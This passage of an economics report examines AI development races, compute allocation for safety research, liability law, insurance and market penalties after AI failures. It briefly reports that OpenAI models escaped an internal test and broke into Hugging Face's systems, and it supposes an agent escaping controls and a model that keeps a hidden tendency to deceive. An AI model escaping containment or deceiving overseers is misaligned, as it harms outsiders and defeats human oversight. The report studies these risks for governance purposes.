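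There is also a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the firms still race. In an account by Dziuda's university, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda gives their reason: "Because other firms are racing." Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it and a disaster costs every firm 20, whoever causes it. At a 60% risk of disaster, winning is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20, or −8. Losing to a rival that runs the same risk is worth −12. The firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, winning is worth 4 more than losing. Winning has positive value only while the risk is below one in three, and each new competitor raises the risk.

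Askell and colleagues had suggested in a footnote that a company might release a system it considers worse than nothing, because it expects a rival's system to be even worse for the company.

The effect of extra resources also depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. More money or computing power per firm always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of doom once AGI arrives if there are few firms and raises it if there are many. This is probably because extra resources change how long firms expect to wait. Firms that expect to gain from AGI want it soon, so they lean towards speed. A shorter wait makes hurrying less urgent and leaves more to spend on safety. Firms that expect to lose from AGI welcome delay, which restrains them from hurrying, but the restraint weakens when extra resources shorten the delay they can hope for.

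A government that rations chips could therefore make a race safer when many firms are competing, but more dangerous when only two or three are. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public developer can sometimes help.

A firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to go slower, because its rivals then have less to fear from slowing down and do so too. In the small race above, when firm A commits to 28%, firm B slows down slightly, the risk falls from 33% to 30%, and A's payoff rises by about 1%. B gains far more than A, so each firm would rather the other made the commitment. The commitment also has to be binding, because once B has slowed down, A would do best to speed up again.

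The same reasoning explains why a firm might sincerely ask for common rules while racing as fast as it can. In the small race, a purely selfish firm would vote for the 10% rule and put 33% into speed until the rule took effect. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that requests for common rules need not be "solely acts of public-minded restraint". A firm's racing also doesn't prove that its request is dishonest. To judge its sincerity, we would have to look at what it does when a binding rule is proposed. A later section does this by examining firms' lobbying.

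Firms could also make winning less important by pledging to share their profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* shows that such a pledge can in theory produce full safety and raise every firm's expected payoff if firms make it before a clear leader has emerged. A firm that is already well ahead has less reason to sign. If the winner of the two-firm race above gave the loser 40% of the prize, each firm would cut its share for speed to 14%, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.33 to 0.43.

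Models more consistently find that two firms are more dangerous than one than that danger keeps rising as more firms join. Polborn (2025), in *Competitively Irresponsible*, finds that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that adding more makes firms less reckless. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition can make firms deploy too early, but can also make them wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experiments.

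### How far an agreement would slow the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, the transition takes 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the probability is about 4%. This rule ignores everyone except the three developers, so it is optimal for the industry but not for society. In Gan's scenario, even owners who cared only about their own stakes would choose a very cautious pace if they could bind each other to it.

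Gan separates two causes of the developers' hurry. Each of the three bears only about a third of the danger its speed creates, since a catastrophe destroys the stakes of all three, and each wants the prize for arriving first. A developer discounts later profits by 0.25% a month, so if it counts a third of the danger, a month's delay is worthwhile only if it removes at least 0.75 percentage points of accumulated hazard. At racing speed a month's delay would remove 8.3 points, so bearing only a third of the danger cannot explain why nobody waits. Gan attributes the rest of the hurry to the contest for the prize.

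The size of that remainder depends on the assumed strength of the contest, which Gan sets so that racing developers put half of their computing power into research. Gan therefore takes the race as given and works out how strongly firms must care about winning for racing to make sense. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan uses 25% instead, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with over 90% in the main case. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the scientists.

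Restraint by a single developer achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. Rules that only require safety work also leave much of the risk. If every developer had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety but could still race, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of AI development. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race.

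### Where the computing power for safety should come from

A developer that wants to do more safety research has to take chips from something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking them from customer service with taking them from capability research, which makes stronger models. If the chips come from customer service, stronger models arrive on schedule but customers get less service in the meantime. If they come from capability research, safety researchers have more time before each stronger model arrives, but current models stay in use longer and customers wait longer for better ones.

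The hazard, or chance per month of losing control of AI, is

(h + k·v)·e^(−S)

where *h* is the danger of having models of the current capability in use, *k* the danger of each step to a stronger model, *v* the speed of progress and *S* the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves all later danger. If *H* is the hazard added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

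The developer starts with 50% of its chips in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. A regulator may reduce customers' services over the 18 months by up to 11.5%, or about two months of average service. If the regulator moves chips from serving customers to safety research and schedules more of that research early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. In both cases *H* falls by nearly half. Safety research helps most when done early because the knowledge protects against all later risks. Within the same limits, the best tested rule that also cuts capability research lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point.

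Which source of chips is better depends mainly on what happens to the research chips after the 18 months. If customers can then use more than 63.5% of the computing power, they lose a lot when the work finishes late, so the chips should come from customers now. If they can't, some chips should come from capability research too. Some should also come from capability research if it already uses most of the chips, because cutting it causes little delay in that case. Gan reads Anthropic's accounts as showing that at least 73% of the company's computing budget goes to something other than paying customers, a large enough share to make capability research the better source.

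The reductions in risk depend on a judgement about how much safety research achieves. The AI Futures Project guessed that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match. Anyone who doubts that a year of research would help so much would expect smaller gains. Half of the learning in the model needs no dedicated chips, and the rest has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

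In Gan's model, the regulator controls a single developer that always complies, and a 12-month limit on delay takes the place of rivals. The results show how much safety society could achieve, but not how much a firm would choose. A firm loses revenue when it moves chips away from customers, so a measure with only a small downside for the regulator may look expensive to the firm's owners.

### The owners would die too

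The owners of an AI company would die too if its product killed everyone, so they may already count much of the danger, and the case for market failure would then be weaker than it looks. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that the race stops being such a game once the racers count loss of control among their own losses. Biological weapons may be a precedent. *Information Hazards in AI Races* mentions the argument that states have rarely used these weapons partly because they are likely to infect the side that uses them.

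*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) provides the best theoretical support. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only if at least one firm gets ahead of safety research. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced and by 5% if both kept to the safe pace. Racing is worth more to them if it carries a constant yearly risk of disaster below 5%, and less if the risk is higher.

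When the risk of catastrophe is low, the firms race. In a middle range, racing and restraint are both equilibria, because each firm's best choice is to do what it expects the other to do. When the risk is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep to a safe pace without government intervention.

This result differs from those of Armstrong and colleagues and the small race above, although in all of these models a disaster leaves the firms with nothing. In those races the firms choose once and the winner takes the prize. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line. A firm that falls slightly behind loses only some of its profit, and it can speed up as soon as its rival does. The self-preservation argument is therefore much stronger for a long competition in which firms can watch each other than for a short race to a decisive lead.

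#### Rivals who can't see or trust each other

Even in the long competition, restraint depends on firms knowing what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anybody responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, knowledge makes a race more dangerous because teams choose only once, so a leader that learns of a close runner-up can protect its lead only by cutting safety. Firms that can respond to each other can also use knowledge to detect cheating. Frontier developers release new models every few months, which is closer to a repeated game, so secrecy about internal models probably makes the race more dangerous overall.

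*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same two economists, studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. It examines why coordination is hard, and quotes two AI executives on the problem. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so," and Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. In the model, if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends at some point. If each firm finds out only after a delay, each wants to stop second, and if the delay is long enough, they may race until disaster is certain. The same can happen if each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop.

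Experimental evidence also suggests that people respond strongly to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a rival's unsafe choice in the previous round strongly predicted a player's own. Players made fewer unsafe choices when their own risk was highest, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that risk had no effect. The players' lives were not at stake, so the experiment provides little evidence about how fear of death would change behaviour.

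#### Disagreement about the risk

An owner who thinks disaster is very unlikely has little reason to slow down, however much he values his life. Suppose that in the two-firm race, firm B believes the risk is half of what it really is. B then raises the share it devotes to speed from 33% to 57%. Firm A judges the risk correctly, but raises its own share to 38% because its rival is now faster. The probability of disaster rises from 33% to 49%, and B, which underestimated the risk, wins six times out of ten.

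Polborn reaches a starker version of this result in a model whose players differ in how much they value winning. They all end up equally active, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. Self-preservation would then restrain the industry only as much as it restrains the most reckless firm. Firm error and market failure combine here, because one firm's misjudgement changes what is profitable for the others.

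#### Everyone else's losses

Even an owner who had no rivals and knew the true risk would accept more danger than most people would want, because the risk of death is shared equally and the profits are not. Suppose each person values staying alive at 100, and safe AI would bring the owner a gain of 50 and an ordinary person a gain of 5. The owner would go ahead at any risk below 33%, while the ordinary person would object to any risk above 5%. These numbers are invented, and very rich people might value further wealth less than in this example. But fear of death would make the owner as cautious as everyone else only if his stake were worth no more to him than AI's general benefits are to them.

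*Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* estimates how much society should be willing to spend to reduce that risk. In most of its simulations, spending at least 1% of GDP a year for a decade is worthwhile, even without counting the benefits to future generations. For the United States, that would be roughly $300 billion a year. The optimal amount averages above 8% of GDP. Spending little makes sense mainly where the risk of extinction is low and the money would do little to reduce it.

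Self-preservation also does little to prevent disasters that fall short of extinction. If an AI-assisted epidemic killed a million people at random, an AI developer's owner would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of dying in it. In practice, owners with good doctors and remote houses would face a lower risk.

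## Harms that firms do not pay for

Where owners' fear for their own lives doesn't protect other people, the law relies mainly on liability, which makes whoever causes a harm pay for it. If a firm has to pay $10 trillion for an accident that costs society $10 trillion, the amount of safety spending that is best for the firm rises to the amount that is best for society. Officials don't need to know which precautions work, because the firm has a selfish reason to find out.

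How much liability makes firms pay for the harm they cause depends partly on the rule that courts apply. Under negligence, a firm pays only if the victim shows that it took less care than it should have. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, gives the example in *Your AI Breaks It?* of a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off somebody's hand. The owner has to pay even after taking reasonable precautions, because keeping a tiger is abnormally dangerous. Weil would treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

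The difference matters most for dangers that nobody knows how to remove. In the first section's example, a firm that spends the socially optimal $6.9 billion on safety still has a 0.01% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, an expected loss of $1 billion. Under negligence, the victims bear that loss, so the firm may launch a product whose benefits don't justify the remaining danger. Negligence also requires a court to decide how much care was enough, which is hard when experts disagree about what works.

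### When the harm is larger than the company

Under either rule, a company can lose no more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this limit changes behaviour. A person with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything. In the same way, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

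In the first section's example, the firm now minimises

s + 0.10·e^(−s)·A

where *A* is its assets in billions of dollars, including the value of its business. As long as the assets are smaller than the harm, strict liability makes the firm spend s = ln(0.10·A). The table assumes harm of $10 trillion, and that a court applying negligence would require the socially optimal $6.9 billion.

| Assets | Spending under strict liability | Remaining risk under strict liability | Spending under negligence |
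| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 billion | $2.3 billion | 1% | $2.3 billion |
| $1 trillion | $4.6 billion | 0.1% | $4.6 billion |
| $4 trillion | $6.0 billion | 0.025% | $6.9 billion |
| $10 trillion | $6.9 billion | 0.01% | $6.9 billion |

For a firm with $1 trillion in assets, full liability raises safety spending from $2.3 billion to $4.6 billion, but the risk is still ten times the social target.

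Negligence can work better than strict liability because a firm that meets the standard pays nothing. In this example, meeting the standard is cheaper than being negligent and risking bankruptcy only if the firm has at least about $3.7 trillion. In *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, MacMinn (2002) finds that strict liability induces more care when precautions cost money, so which rule works better depends on the details of the model.

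Limited assets also affect whether a firm launches a product. Suppose a product would earn the firm $7 billion and benefit nobody else. A firm with $1 trillion in assets expects to pay $5.6 billion for safety and accidents together, so it launches the product. But the lowest possible cost to society is $7.9 billion, which is more than the product's benefit, so the firm should not launch it.

Real developers may have less to lose than this firm. If the firm in the example had only Anthropic's $131 billion in cash at stake, it would spend $2.6 billion. Victims could also claim the rest of the business, but an accident large enough to produce such claims would probably destroy much of its value. In a bankruptcy, secured lenders are paid before accident victims, so a developer that borrows against its chips leaves less for the victims.

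### Gambles with other people's losses

Because shareholders have limited liability, they can lose the value of their shares but don't owe the company's debts. This can make a gamble attractive to them even when it is bad for society. Suppose a company worth $50 billion can release a model now, with a 90% chance of gaining $20 billion and a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is $82 billion. The shareholders have an expected gain of $13 billion, because in the bad case they lose only their $50 billion. If a year of testing would remove the danger but cut the gain to $10 billion, the shareholders would rather release the model now.

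If the company were worth $100 billion, the same gamble would be worth only $8 billion to its owners, so they would choose the testing. Successful companies therefore have more reason to be careful than struggling ones. Investors who own shares across the whole economy would also bear some of the harm through their other holdings, but founders and employees often have most of their wealth in one company.

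A young firm that needs capital may also give little weight to losses that are years away. If its investors require a return of 30% a year, a $100 billion loss in ten years counts as $7.3 billion today. With the accident function used above, the firm would spend nothing to prevent it. At a required return of 5%, the loss counts as $61 billion and the firm would spend $1.8 billion.

Such impatience may be rational for the firm. If capital costs 30% a year, ignoring the distant loss maximises profit, and the harm to outsiders is a market failure. But if executives ignore the loss because they expect to leave before it occurs, shareholders suffer too, and better-designed executive pay would make the company safer and richer.

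### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil observes that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. Weil proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages (money a court awards on top of compensation) in cases where something smaller went wrong.

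The following numbers are invented and simplify the idea. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. The expected cost is $10 billion, but no court could collect it afterwards. Suppose the same flaw has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident, in which an AI agent escapes its controls and does $50 million of damage. The court would set

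punitive damages = expected cost of the catastrophe / probability of the smaller accident

which is $100 billion. Before the release, the developer therefore expects to pay 10% of $100 billion, exactly the expected cost of the catastrophe. Smaller accidents also tend to come sooner, so even impatient investors would notice.

The example also shows why Weil wants developers to carry insurance. An award of $100 billion would take most of Anthropic's cash, and if the smaller accident had only a 1% chance, the award would be $1 trillion. In a talk that the Berkman Klein Center describes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil proposes combining strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, so that a developer that could not find an insurer could not go ahead.

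Shavell's model explains why insurance would have to be compulsory. A firm whose assets are a tenth of the harm it might cause would spend nine-tenths of its premium on losses it would never have paid. But compulsory insurance only makes firms careful if insurers can observe their precautions and set premiums accordingly. Otherwise, a fully insured firm gains nothing from care. In one of Shavell's examples, a utility worth $200 million might pay for extra safety inspections to protect its own money, then skip them once it holds a $1 billion policy. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such requirements can shut out firms with few assets whose activities would have been worthwhile.

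Insurers that can observe how careful developers are may help reduce risk as well as charge for it. LawAI, a research institute, gives the example of fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, so its owner gains only part of the benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole street gains nearly all of it. An insurer that covered every frontier developer would have a similar reason to pay for safety research that each developer would prefer to leave to its rivals.

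#### Objections to relying on liability

Causation is often hard to prove. Even when a chat log records a chatbot's dangerous advice, lawyers can dispute whether the advice caused the harm. If criminals use three companies' models and a search engine to plan a cyberattack, a victim may never learn which model mattered. Strict liability doesn't solve this, because the victim still has to show who caused the harm.

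No court could award damages after an existential catastrophe, so Weil's proposal works only if smaller accidents come first. A developer could also prevent those accidents without preventing the catastrophe, for instance by training a model not to commit small, visible frauds while leaving its tendency to deceive intact. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this problem and proposes basing punitive damages heavily on how closely the risk of the smaller accident is connected to the risk of catastrophe, so that a firm pays most for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. A court would then have to estimate both that connection and the probability of an unprecedented event, and overestimating the probability by a factor of ten would make the award ten times too high.

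Heavy liability can also deter useful products. A developer that pays for all the harm its model does but collects only part of the benefit will release too little. One remedy Nottingham describes is to charge companies for the harm and subsidise innovation separately. The public could then see how large the charges and subsidies are, whereas a weak liability rule subsidises risk without anybody voting for it. The subsidy would have to reward companies for benefits to others, because refunding the damages would cancel the deterrent.

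Liability's effect on disclosure is harder to fix. Safety tests and internal warnings can become evidence against the company that produced them, so a negligence rule may give a firm a reason not to look for risks. Strict liability reduces this problem because victims don't have to prove what the firm knew. Weil's punitive damages bring back part of the problem because the size of the award depends on evidence about catastrophic risk, and the developer holds much of that evidence.

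Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees with Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. The objections above support their view for catastrophes, since regulators can act before anyone suffers harm. For smaller accidents, liability has the advantage of not needing a regulator who understands the technology. Weil's proposal would require changes to American law, which generally requires plaintiffs to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages.

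### Lawsuits and proposed laws

Many of the lawsuits against AI developers concern harm to individual users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. In the same month, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families and victims, filed three suits accusing OpenAI of negligence, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a case in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept their daughter alive. The courts have yet to test these allegations.

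An early case against Character.AI, a chatbot company, suggests how courts may treat such claims. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide proceed and treated the app as a product for her claims about design defects. Manufacturers can be liable for defective products without proof of negligence. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

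Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors concerned copyright rather than injuries caused by a model. It equals about 1% of the cash that the company later reported. Developers can afford claims of this size, so liability gives them a reason to take care. Because of the judgment-proof problem, it gives them much less reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt them, since they could not pay the full damages.

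Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would change developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective design. The RISE Act would protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models, if the developers publish technical information. That protection would reward disclosure but leave more of the cost of errors with the professionals, who can switch models but can't retrain them.

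### What insurers will and won't cover

Ordinary business insurance policies have often covered losses from AI because they didn't mention it, which lawyers call "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that this is ending. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The broadest clause excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel.

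*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) found that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, but that nobody would know how widely they applied them until policies came up for renewal. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

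Some insurers do sell policies specifically for AI. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering one, developed by the startup Armilla, that covers businesses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. But most companies haven't bought AI-specific cover, according to Erin Kenneally, quoted in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026). Kenneally's company plans to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, so it stands to gain if this market grows.

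The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. A business without insurance has more reason to demand a safer model, as in Tsoy's travel agency example, or to ask the developer to pay for any losses. A developer that promises to reimburse losses takes the cost back. Some of Anthropic's promises have no upper limit, according to its S-1, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

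Developers also struggle to insure themselves. In 2025, people familiar with OpenAI's policy disagreed about its size but agreed that it fell far short of potential claims, according to the Financial Times (*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*). Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead, according to EconoFact, and Anthropic reportedly used some of its own funds for the copyright settlement. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that "no single insurer" may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophe, and that the whole industry may not either, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

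Insurers may refuse a risk even when they expect modest losses on average. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the accidents are independent, its yearly payments will exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years. If all the businesses use the same model and fail together, the expected payment is still $100 million a year, but about once a century the insurer owes $10 billion. In Lyons's example, a faulty AI vision system approves an entire production run, and one defect leads to thousands of identical claims. Insurers also have little loss history for estimating how often such shared failures will happen.

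Insurers' reluctance is therefore better evidence that AI losses are uncertain and may arrive together than that developers underestimate AI's dangers. It also suggests that insurers cannot yet tell careful developers from careless ones. Kenneally says that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents, so insurers can't just reuse their old checklists. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers still never developed a way to verify clients' precautions well enough to keep risk down. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation.

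Until insurers can verify developers' precautions, a shortage of insurance may make developers more careful about losses they can afford, because they have to pay for these themselves. It does not make them more careful about losses that exceed their assets. Even in a mature market, people will not be able to infer the risk of extinction from insurers' prices. An insurer loses no more in an extinction than in any other disaster that bankrupts it, so it has no financial reason to distinguish between them.

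## How customers and investors react to accidents

Even when no court or insurer makes a firm pay for an accident, its customers may leave and its lenders may charge more. The reputational penalty is the fall in a firm's value after a failure, beyond what it pays in fines, damages and repairs. A large enough penalty would make safety profitable without any new law. In the first section's example, a firm that faces only $20 billion in direct costs would spend $0.7 billion on safety and have a 5% chance of an accident. If lost business raised the total to $240 billion, the firm would spend $3.2 billion and the chance would fall to 0.4%.

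### How an event study works

Economists usually measure the penalty with an event study, which compares a firm's share price after an accident with the price that the market's movement predicts. The difference is the abnormal return:

AR = R − (α + β·M)

Here *R* is the share's return over a day or two and *M* is the market's return over the same days. Researchers estimate α and β from the months before the accident, and β measures how strongly the share usually follows the market.

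A hypothetical company is worth $200 billion and has an α of zero and a β of 1.2. On the day of an accident, the market falls by 1% and the company's shares fall by 5.2%. The market's fall accounts for 1.2 percentage points of that drop, so the abnormal return is −4%, a loss of $8 billion. If investors expect fines, damages and repairs to total $3 billion, the reputational penalty is the remaining $5 billion.

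Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to accidents. If a share typically moves by 2% a day without an accident, a two-day abnormal fall must exceed about 5.5% to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Averaging over 50 unrelated accidents lowers the threshold to about 0.8%. Event studies are therefore much better at estimating the average effect of a type of accident than the effect of a single one.

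As the first section noted, even a significant fall does not prove that the firm should have spent more on safety. Suppose an extra inspection costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a dangerous defect by one percentage point. The inspection is profitable only if a defect would cost the firm more than $5 billion. If the firm would lose $8 billion from a defect that is noticed, and managers expect every defect to be noticed, the inspection is worth its cost. But if they expect half of all defects to go unnoticed, the expected loss per defect is $4 billion, and a profit-maximising firm skips the inspection.

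### Recalls, plane crashes and pollution

The best-known evidence that markets punish firms for dangerous products comes from drug and car recalls. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) estimated that a recall lowers a firm's value by about twelve times the recall's direct cost. The car data included 63 recalls between 1975 and 1981. The paper also found that competitors lost value, which supports the idea that one firm's accident can hurt its whole industry.

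Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls after correcting problems in the data, and found little evidence of significant losses for either the manufacturers or their rivals. Later studies of recalls still differ on the size of the effect. The factor of twelve is therefore best read as a sign of how large the penalty can be, not as a typical value.

Plane crashes are a good test of whether markets punish carelessness, because investigators usually establish who was at fault. *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) found that airlines lost about 2% of their share value after crashes that were their own fault, but no significant amount after other crashes. Higher insurance premiums explained only part of the loss. Investors apparently also expected travellers to distinguish carelessness from bad luck, as customers must if a market is to reward care.

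Scheraga and Ornstein argue in *Market forces and airline safety* that the large movements in airline share prices after accidents give airlines no direct motive to improve safety. They attribute these movements to the use of airline shares as short-term investments. Investors also seem to pay little attention to warnings before a crash, since an airline's share price does not change significantly when the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, announces a penalty against it.

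Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether less profitable airlines have more accidents. The study followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's profits, so that the cost of an accident could not explain the low profits. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

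That estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. It becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline only with itself in other years, so it is unlikely to arise just because well-managed airlines are both more profitable and safer. For small carriers, the same rise in margin was associated with about 16% to 21% fewer accidents, while large carriers showed no clear effect. There were too few accidents to prove that the groups differ, but reports of less serious incidents show the same pattern more strongly.

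Rose suggests that regulators may have watched the largest airlines more closely, or that those airlines could borrow more easily. The study suggests that competition can reduce safety when it lowers profits, even in a regulated industry. This fits the previous section's argument that a struggling company has less reason to be careful. The study does not measure how customers or investors respond to a crash.

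Pollution gives the opposite result from drug recalls and crashes. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000. According to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, they measured abnormal returns over two days around the first press report, and had the fines for 148 cases. Polluters lost a significant amount of value, but on average the loss was about as large as their legal penalties, which left almost nothing to attribute to damaged reputation. Firms with larger legal penalties also lost more value.

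Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced this finding and then repeated the analysis on newer cases. Share prices fell less in those cases, and the reputational penalties were again statistically insignificant.

### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

The most likely reason for the contrast is that a reputational penalty comes from people who do business with the firm. Passengers who learn that an airline skips maintenance can protect themselves by flying with another. But people who live downstream from a chemical plant may never have bought anything from its owner, and the plant's customers get the same chemicals whether or not it pollutes the river. Those customers may disapprove, but one who switches to a cleaner and more expensive supplier bears the whole extra cost while the people downstream get the benefit.

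Catastrophic harm from AI is mostly like pollution, since many of the victims would have no dealings with the developer responsible. The developer's customers might be among the victims too, but they could not have protected themselves by switching, because preventing catastrophe is a public good even among customers. A business that switches from a careless developer to a careful one gets a more reliable chatbot, but it remains just as exposed to an epidemic that the careless developer's model helps to cause.

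We should expect more market discipline when an AI accident harms the customer. If an agent deletes a client's database or leaks its documents, the client has an obvious reason to leave. Protecting customers may also prevent some harm to outsiders, because a model that reliably follows instructions is less likely to attack anyone unprompted. But that reliability also makes the model more useful to customers who want to do harm.

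Hugging Face was such an outsider. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and full records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). A large customer could have threatened to take its business elsewhere, but Hugging Face had to rely on public pressure and the law.

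Accidents that harm outsiders can still cost shareholders money in other ways. Investors may expect a disaster to bring strict new rules, and employees may not want to work for the company responsible. The pollution studies suggest that such effects are small for ordinary violations. The effects might be much larger for an accident that killed thousands of people, but we cannot estimate how much larger from those studies.

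### Share prices after AI failures

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures lowered firm value. Small firms lost more than large ones, and recent failures cost more than earlier ones. Accuracy failures reduced value the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

This order is roughly what one would expect if investors react more to failures that harm customers than to failures that harm outsiders. An inaccurate service lets down the person who pays for it, while an unfair one often harms people the company has turned away. But the failures may also differ in severity. If wrong answers cost clients millions and few people noticed the biased ones, the order would be the same even if investors cared equally about both kinds of harm.

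*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found an average abnormal loss of 21% at five American financial companies after AI incidents, about ten times what airlines lost after crashes that were their fault. With only five firms, one very large loss could produce this average. For example, four losses of 5% and one of 85% average 21%. The rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days, so the study provides little evidence that one firm's AI failure seriously hurts its competitors.

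Research on cyberattacks shows how much these results can depend on method. Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024) studied listed firms hit by cyber incidents between 2012 and 2022 and found abnormal returns similar to those in earlier work. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, covered the same years but accounted for wider price swings around news and for firms' returns moving together when events cluster. With these corrections, it found no statistically significant effect across the market.

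The correction matters for AI because AI failures also cluster and many resemble cyber incidents. It also complicates the contrast between harm to customers and harm to outsiders, since a data breach often harms a firm's own customers. Perhaps customers expect every company to be hacked eventually, or cannot tell which one leaked their details. A large reputational penalty appears to require harm to customers, but such harm does not always lead to one.

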